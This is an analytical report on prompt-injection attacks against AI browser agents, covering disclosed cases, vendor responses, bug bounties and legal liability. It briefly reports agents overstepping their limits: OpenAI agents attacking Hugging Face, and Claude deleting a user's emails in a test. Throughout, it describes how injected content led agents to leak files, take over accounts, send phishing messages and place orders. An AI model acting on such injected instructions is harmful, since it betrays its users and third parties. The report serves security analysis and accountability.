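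Four of the seven products (Atlas in agent mode, Chrome, Claude and Comet) let the agent read a frame embedded in the page from a different website, which the same-origin policy forbids an ordinary script to do. Atlas in agent mode and Claude could also read a password that the screen showed only as dots. Only Claude could run its own code on a page. Copilot in Edge did not read any frames, but it was the only agent that read tabs from different sites without asking for permission.

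The researchers stole data between sites on Atlas, both from a frame to the page around it and from a page to a frame inside it. In Claude, Comet and Chrome, they found the conditions for the same attack but no working injection, though they had not tried very hard to find one. Their basic test was to ask the agent to do what the page instructed, which Atlas did and the other three refused to do.

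All the companies had more than 60 days' notice before the paper came out. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection from start to finish. The University of Washington later added that Perplexity had declined too and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. (The Roesner and Kohlbrenner project page lists Firefox both among those that declined and among those that never replied, which is presumably a slip.)

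OpenAI had a point, because a real attacker can't count on a user asking the agent to obey the page. But OpenAI also says that some injections will always get through, and the study was about what happens when one does. Wang and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing evidence by testing planted instructions on Atlas.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid these browsers for now. They warn especially about Claude's extension because it can run code on web pages, which Zenity's account takeovers depended on. An academic team and a security company found the same weak point separately, and Anthropic had heard from both by the spring.

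### The cases side by side

| Finder and product | Reported | What the attack achieved | Company's reply | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim Security, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Leak of an organisation's data | Rated critical | May 2025 | None reported |
| Brave, Comet | 25 July 2025 | Takeover of the user's Perplexity account | Said it was fixed | From 27 July 2025 | Brave found it incomplete |
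| Tenable, ChatGPT | By November 2025 | Leak of memories and chats | Worked with the finder | Some flaws, no dates given | Several attacks still worked on GPT-5 |
| Zenity Labs, Comet | 22 October 2025 | Leak of local files | Rated critical | 11 February 2026 | Confirmed on 13 February |
| Zenity Labs, Claude in Chrome | 27 December 2025 | Copied inbox, account takeovers | "Informative" | None reported | Finder says risks persisted in August 2026 |
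| Zenity Labs, Atlas | 11 January 2026 | Phishing messages, Amazon order | Acknowledged on 17 February | General updates in 2026 | None reported |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Atlas | Early 2026 | Theft of data between sites | Declined | None reported | None reported |
| LayerX, Claude in Chrome | 27 April 2026 | Orders from another extension | Patched, full fix pending | 6 May 2026, partial | Manifold found a related attack still possible in July |
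| LayerX, six products | By June 2026 | Theft of credentials | Varied | Atlas only | Anthropic's patch failed |

### Whether a successful injection is a vulnerability

These replies reflect a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. Security engineers generally use the word for a flaw that lets an attacker break a rule the product is supposed to enforce, and they expect the maker to repair it. A successful injection breaks such a rule, since strangers are not supposed to control the user's browser. But no repair will make a language model impossible to deceive, so a company can treat the report as another example of a known limitation.

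Zenity Labs comes close to this position, even though it publicises such attacks. It says of its Atlas findings that "there is no bug to patch", because an agent's purpose is to read content and act on it.

This seems too pessimistic about Zenity's own work. Perplexity took away the Comet agent's access to local files, so a calendar invitation could still deceive the agent but could no longer make it leak them. OpenAI could likewise have enforced the confirmation for WhatsApp messages in code, as it did for the purchase button, and Anthropic could restrict where Claude's extension runs code. Each change would make the product somewhat less useful, and the order placed through Rufus shows that attackers might still find a way around it. But each would still be a repair that a finder could test.

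A sensible rule would be to treat an injection as a vulnerability whenever ordinary software could have prevented the harm even though the model was deceived. By that standard, "informative" was the wrong label for a report of an email that led to the takeover of three accounts. Ordinary software can't prevent the harm when the agent does something its user might have wanted, such as replying to a message, but with the attacker's words. In those cases, the company can only lower the attack's success rate.

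### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty programme has to draw this line in writing, because it pays outsiders for some reports and not for others.

Google offers up to $20,000 for reports of breaches of the security boundaries of Chrome's agent. Parker announced the offer along with new guidelines on how outsiders can test the agent. Getting the agent to act on a site outside the task may count as a breach, but getting Gemini to write something foolish does not. In October 2025, Google opened a separate programme for its AI products. It pays the most for attacks that change a victim's account or data, up to $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses. It excludes jailbreaks and other complaints about a model's answers, which Google asks people to send through the product's feedback button.

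OpenAI has long paid people who report conventional security flaws, and in 2025 it raised its top reward for exceptional ones to $100,000. That programme excluded problems with what its models say. In March 2026 it opened a second programme for reports of safety problems. This one covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent, including a browser agent. To qualify, the attack must lead to a harmful action or a leak of the user's data, and it must work at least half the time.

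OpenAI requires attacks to be reproducible because a model may behave differently each time, and staff need to see an attack work to assess it. But the threshold is very high compared with the risk. An injection that worked one time in ten would not qualify, although an attacker who sent it widely could still hijack many agents. The threshold is also far above the success rates that companies report for their latest models, so the programme may miss many of the attacks that still work.

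Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for reports of flaws in Copilot. It reasonably excludes injections that affect only the person who carries them out. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that critical flaws in any of its online services would qualify for a reward, even if the service had no reward programme of its own.

Anthropic advertised rewards of up to $25,000 in 2025, but these were for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safety rules across many subjects. Its decisions on the Chrome extension suggest that it accepts reports of flaws in the extension's code more readily than reports of attacks that persuade Claude. It tracked ClaudeBleed as an open problem but ruled that the account takeovers fell outside its disclosure programme.

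Perplexity's decisions are harder to explain with one rule. It rated a leak of local files as critical, but it closed LayerX's report on stolen credentials and declined the University of Washington's report. Perplexity may have treated the file leak differently because the fix was obvious.

### When a flaw gets a public number

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, so that customers, journalists and security software can all refer to the same thing. Large software makers can usually assign numbers for their own products, so the company responsible for a flaw is often the first to decide whether it gets one.

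Most CVE entries tell customers to install an update. Companies that run online services have often not requested CVE numbers, because they fix flaws on their own servers and customers have nothing to do. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act, which is why EchoLeak has one. Tenable, by contrast, refers readers to its own advisories for its ChatGPT findings.

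A model's general tendency to follow injected text can't get a CVE number, because it is a kind of weakness and not a flaw in a particular product. A report that a company closes as "informative" is unlikely to get one either. A buyer who compares products by counting CVE entries may therefore prefer the company that acknowledges the fewest flaws.

### Attacks on real users

All the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers on accounts they controlled. Public records don't always make this clear. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) classes Zenity's WhatsApp attack as an incident that harmed users, although the same entry describes it as a proof of concept. Ten months earlier, its *Prompt Injection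 Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) had classed another Atlas flaw as only a hazard, because nobody had reported any harm. A count of the monitor's incidents would therefore include an attack that had no victim.

Threat reports from 2026 show that people other than researchers now plant instructions for AI systems. In February, Microsoft's security researchers described companies that hid instructions behind "Summarise with AI" buttons on their websites, telling the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days they found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The companies were seeking favourable recommendations rather than trying to steal anything, and Microsoft counted attempts whether or not the assistant obeyed.

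Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March that a scam site had used hidden text to try to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. In April, Google published the results of a search of archived public web pages for injected instructions. Many were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or attempts to keep AI agents away. Relatively few were malicious, and those were mostly crude, but the number of malicious ones had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

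This evidence fits OpenAI's November 2025 statement that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale, but it doesn't rule out that people have lost data. Google searched public pages, so it could not have found an injection in a private email or calendar invitation, where Zenity put its attacks on Claude and Comet. Victims also might not know they were attacked, as in Zenity's attack on Claude.

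The companies are in the best position to notice when a criminal is preparing an attack. Zenity Labs explains that it developed its attack on Comet by trying version after version on accounts it controlled until one worked reliably, and that this process is conspicuous enough to give an attacker away. A criminal would have to rehearse similarly, and many of the failed attempts would pass through the servers of the company that makes the targeted agent.

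## What users and regulators could enforce

A customer who loses money to a hijacked agent would probably turn first to the contract, where the companies' public statements count for little. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, state that they are the "entire agreement" apart from any terms for specific services. A blog post is therefore not part of the contract. If OpenAI failed to patch a flaw after writing that it would patch the flaws it discovered, a customer could argue that the post was misleading, but would struggle to claim breach of contract.

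### What the contracts promise

OpenAI provides its consumer services "as is" and does not warrant that a customer's content will be secure. It accepts no liability for indirect losses, including lost data. It caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are stricter. They disclaim any warranty of security and exclude both direct and indirect damages, "even if the damages are foreseeable". That phrase matters because Anthropic has publicly foreseen prompt injection. The terms also cap Anthropic's liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater.

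The May 2024 version of Google's general terms for US users was a little more generous. Google promised to provide its services with reasonable skill and care, so a customer could argue that it had failed to meet that standard. It capped its liability at $200 or 12 months' fees.

OpenAI and Anthropic also make the user responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have a section on "dots", the company's personal agents, and related features. It makes users responsible for the actions these agents take "on your behalf", for overseeing them, and for the resulting transactions. OpenAI added the section in the autumn of 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

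A customer could dispute whether this clause covers an injected action, since an agent that sends money to a thief is arguably acting on the thief's behalf. California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms, and courts there may interpret an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it. Anthropic's terms leave less room for this argument. They make users responsible for "all Actions", defined as things Claude does on the user's behalf based on the user's inputs, and add that those inputs may include third-party content. An attacker's email could well count as such content.

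The two companies differ most on indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses and legal costs. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations for one. Anthropic asks every consumer to cover claims arising from their use of the service or from Claude's actions. If an attacker hijacked a user's Claude agent and made it forward a friend's medical letter, and the friend sued Anthropic, Anthropic could try to pass the cost to the user. The liability cap wouldn't limit the friend's claim, because the friend never accepted Anthropic's terms.

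Business customers can enforce somewhat more. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation. A business might use this warranty if a control, such as a confirmation before sending messages, didn't work as described, but it would first have to show that the page describing the control counts as documentation. OpenAI also promises to follow certain security measures and to give customers an auditor's report once a year on request. If it breaks the security promise, a customer can claim indirect losses too, but the total claim still can't exceed 12 months' fees unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully.

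| Terms | Security | Maximum liability | Who indemnifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | No warranty | 12 months' fees or $100 | Businesses and organisations only |
| Anthropic, consumer | No warranty | Six months' fees or $100 | Every user |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Must follow its stated measures | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | OpenAI for intellectual property; the customer for misuse and its own content |

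None of this helps a business much with a product still in testing. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows the same exclusion in the business terms dated January 2026. Agents often spend a long time in preview or beta, and a company delays its liability by keeping them there. OpenAI also excludes "Elevated Risk" features from its standard warranties, which has a similar effect.

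### If an injected agent sends money

Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month asks an agent to deal with the bills in her inbox while she is logged in to her bank. One bill contains hidden instructions, and the agent transfers $3,000 to an attacker.

Under the consumer terms, she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and only if she first established that the company was liable. OpenAI's terms bar class actions and send most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. She could opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening her account, or go to a small claims court, but the cap would still apply.

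She is more likely to recover the money from her bank. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, require the bank to bear all or nearly all of the loss if the transfer was unauthorised and she reports it promptly. Carelessness does not increase her share of the loss, and the bank has the burden of proving that the transfer was authorised.

The difficulty is that a transfer counts as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. Even then, the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the means of access. In the official commentary's example, a consumer who lends a card to a relative must cover anything the relative takes beyond the agreed amount, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting the relative's transfers.

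The bank would compare the agent to the relative. It could add that its records show only an ordinary log-in, since an agent that shares the browser's cookies and passwords is, as the blog Educated Guesswork puts it, "basically the user". She could reply that software is not a person and that the attacker initiated the transfer, much as a thief does with malware. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. I think her argument is better, because the exception concerns people the consumer chose to trust, and she didn't choose the attacker. But the attacker never obtained her password, so the fraud example doesn't quite fit either.

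OpenAI's clause on transactions should not defeat her claim against the bank. The Act voids any agreement, with the bank or anyone else, that waives a consumer's rights under it. The bank might still cite the clause as evidence that she had given the agent authority.

The analysis is different for a credit card. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is authorised if the person using the card had even apparent authority, meaning the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable to believe that person had permission. A shop that receives an order from a customer's logged-in account has good reason to believe this.

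OpenAI's newest payment product, ChatGPT Wallet, produces better evidence. It was announced on 13 November 2026 for some Pro subscribers in the United States. Before each purchase, it shows the user the merchant, items, total and card, and asks for an identity check such as Face ID. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that each approval creates a record. That record would help a user whose agent bought something other than what they approved, but it would hurt a user who approved a fraudulent purchase without reading the screen.

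According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, cardholders keep their existing protections for eligible disputes, and OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance within limits such as a maximum amount. If an injected instruction caused a purchase within those limits, the user would have approved that type of purchase but not that specific one. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* list separate terms for the wallet, which would also affect the outcome of a dispute.

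In the European Union, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the customer's credentials isn't enough by itself to prove that the customer consented. For many online transfers, the bank must also show the customer the amount and the recipient before the customer confirms. This requirement would stop an agent from completing the $3,000 transfer alone, but a customer who confirmed without looking would find it harder to argue that the payment was unauthorised. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose the right to a refund, and banks may well argue that this includes anyone who left an agent logged in after so many public warnings.

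### When a security claim is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce it, but many states have similar laws that allow customers to sue.

A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that an attack took place. Microsoft settled a 2002 FTC case over security claims about its Passport log-in service, although the FTC did not allege a break-in. Zoom settled a 2020 case in which the FTC accused it of advertising end-to-end encryption for video meetings while holding keys that could give it access to them.

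Product descriptions are legally riskier than they look, because a description can be false on the day it appears. If Chrome sometimes skipped the human approval that Google has described to corporate buyers as a requirement, that description would be much easier to challenge legally than Google's aim of making attacks difficult and costly. Google could answer that buyers of enterprise software also read its more cautious technical posts. A competitor that lost sales might also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal false advertising law, over a false description.

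Aims are mostly safe from such claims because nobody can prove them false. A broken promise can be deceptive, particularly if the company never meant to keep it or had no reasonable basis for thinking it could. OpenAI's plan to bring Lockdown Mode to consumers would have been a fair test of this if the company had advertised the plan and then dropped it. Its statement "more on this work soon" is probably too vague to have affected anyone's decision to use the product.

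The admission that prompt injection may never be solved protects OpenAI here, because a customer who read it can hardly claim to have believed that Atlas was immune. But a warning on a help page doesn't make up for a misleading claim in an advertisement. Perplexity has advertised Comet for "staying on top of finances", according to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry. Although that phrase is not a security claim, it invites people to use the agent with their financial accounts, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether users saw the risk explained before doing so.

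### When an admitted risk raises the standard of care

An open warning is a weaker defence against a charge of unfairness, which Section 5 also prohibits, because a practice can be unfair even if the company is honest about it. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

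The main precedent is the FTC's case against Wyndham, a hotel group. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card details of hundreds of thousands of guests. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over its data security and had never told it what standard to meet. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. The court held that a company can be responsible for harm that criminals cause if the harm was foreseeable. It also thought the later break-ins especially weakened Wyndham's claim that it lacked fair notice.

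A company that has published articles about prompt injection can't claim the attack was unforeseeable. This is the best argument against treating the admissions as a legal shield, and it also applies to ordinary negligence claims, because the law generally expects more care when the known risk is greater. But a company can know of a risk that nobody can eliminate without neglecting it, so the FTC would have to identify a reasonable step the company failed to take.

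Individual reports of attacks are therefore more dangerous to a company than its general acknowledgment of prompt injection. After Zenity's reports of account takeovers through Claude in Chrome and phishing messages through Atlas, for instance, a regulator could name a safeguard, estimate its cost and ask why the company hadn't added it. Wyndham got into trouble over the later break-ins because it had much the same kind of specific notice.

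Two other cases limit this argument. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim against D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, because the agency had alleged a risk of harm without identifying any consumer who had suffered it. A claim based on researchers' attacks on browser agents would face the same objection, because the researchers attacked their own accounts. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the laboratory had to do. An order telling a company to "reasonably protect users from prompt injection" might fail for the same reason, while one requiring software to enforce confirmations could survive.

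The companies would also argue that users can avoid the injury by keeping agents logged out of their accounts and reading what an agent proposes before approving it. That argument doesn't apply to other people whose messages are in the user's inbox.

Even if the FTC won, the victims might get nothing. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of recovering consumers' money directly through the courts. It typically obtains an order lasting up to 20 years, with penalties for violating it. Such an order would turn an AI company's loosely worded intention into a legal duty. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million in 2022 over alleged violations of a 2011 order.

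An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Neither report establishes that the inquiry covers prompt injection, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. But the FTC can demand internal documents, so it could obtain the test results, attack logs and lists of known flaws that outsiders lack.

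### The European rules

European law depends less on what a company has said about its product than on how safe the product is. Four laws could plausibly apply to browser agents, but none was written specifically for them.

| Law | Date | How it could apply | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Browsers, extensions and desktop apps | Whether susceptibility to injection is a "vulnerability" |
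| AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Agents that count as high-risk systems | Whether a general agent becomes high-risk through its use |
| AI Act, Article 55 | From 2 August 2025 | The most capable models behind the agents | Whether hijacking one user's agent is a "systemic risk" |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Software that injures people or destroys property or personal data | How to date a product that changes through updates |
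| GDPR, Article 32 | Since 25 May 2018 | Personal data that an agent processes | Who is responsible when the user directs the agent |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the clearest fit. It covers software sold in the EU and lists browsers among the products that need closer scrutiny. It also covers remote processing that a product depends on, so a desktop agent is covered even if its model runs in the cloud. An agent available only through a website is more likely to fall outside the Act.

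Under the reporting rules, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The demonstrations by Brave, Zenity and Check Point wouldn't qualify, because the researchers attacked their own accounts. A real theft through a hijacked browser agent might trigger the duty to report, if the company learned of it.

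The duties that take effect in December 2027 are more demanding. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, based on an assessment of the risks, and fix new ones without delay. They will also have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. By comparison, OpenAI shut Atlas down nine months after launch. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

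Regulators are unlikely to read the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities literally. That reading could keep every browser agent off the market, since their makers all acknowledge that injection sometimes works. It would be more workable to count as vulnerabilities only the routes to harm that ordinary software can close. Whichever reading regulators adopt, the product's maker will no longer be the only one to decide whether a report is merely "informative".

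Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to describing prompt injection. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make a model err. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An agent that books restaurants is not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants for an employer may be, and an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV.

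Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. It requires adversarial testing, mitigation of systemic risks, and "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The security requirement mainly protects the model from theft and unauthorised access, rather than protecting users from the model. Adversarial testing could include prompt injection, but systemic risk means harm on a very large scale, so a single instruction that hijacked millions of agents would be much more likely to qualify than the theft of one user's email. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

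The new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a claim of their own. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, including when a company supplies it through the cloud. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms.

It wouldn't return the subscriber's $3,000, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It does cover the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Claude's deletion of a user's emails in Anthropic's 2025 test is therefore closer to a covered harm than the bank transfer is, provided the emails were private and no free backup could restore them.

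The companies' admissions would hurt them more under this directive than under any of the other laws. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. A company can't use that defence for prompt injection if it has described the problem in its own posts. The recitals, which guide interpretation, also state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The company's remaining argument would be that the public isn't entitled to expect an agent that can't be deceived, because everyone knows that agents can be. Courts would have to decide how much ordinary people really know about this.

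Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It applies to organisations that decide how to use personal data and to those that process it for them. When an employer deploys an agent, the employer is usually in the first group and the AI company in the second, so both have duties. The position is less clear when someone uses an agent at home. The GDPR exempts that person's own household activities, but it doesn't exempt the company.

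The EU's highest court explained how this standard works in a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency. The organisation has to prove that its security was adequate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that it was inadequate. In a prompt injection case, the organisation would therefore have to produce evidence of its safeguards, whereas outsiders usually have to guess at unpublished success rates. The court also held that fear of misuse can count as damage, so a person whose letters leaked from someone else's inbox might claim compensation without having lost any money.

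### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against agents. New attacks developed for the tests raised the success rate against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. A year later the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public for information on securing AI agents and named indirect prompt injection among the threats.

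NIST can't penalise a company for ignoring its advice, but its publications can matter in a dispute because courts and regulators often consult recognised standards when they decide what reasonable care required. If NIST recommended adaptive testing and a company had tested only old attacks, a claimant could cite the recommendation, which would be firmer support than an expert's opinion.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a much more general accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures are not specific to prompt injection, though an auditor with a broad enough remit could check whether a company had repaired the flaws it knew about. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force of its own, but if a company falsely advertised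 that it complied, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

### Who else might sue

Website operators also object to browser agents. On 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity that Perplexity was not authorised to enter Amazon's store or customers' accounts with "disguised or obscured" Comet agents. Amazon argued that agents making purchases must operate transparently so that a service can monitor them and restrict harmful conduct. It sued Perplexity a few days later under computer-access laws.

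The dispute is about whether a website can exclude an agent sent by its own customer, not about injected instructions, but it could still affect who pays for an attack. If agents have to identify themselves, a shop could hold their unusual orders for review. A customer might then argue that a shop that knew it was dealing with an agent should have questioned a new delivery address. Zenity's attack on Atlas placed that kind of order on Amazon.

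Claims by ordinary customers are less likely to produce public rulings. A consumer bound by OpenAI's terms would usually have to bring a claim alone, for a sum capped at about a year's subscription, before an arbitrator whose decision doesn't bind the next one. Few lawyers would take such a case. A bank that has refunded thousands of customers, or an employer whose confidential files have leaked, would have more money at stake and so more reason to dispute who was responsible.
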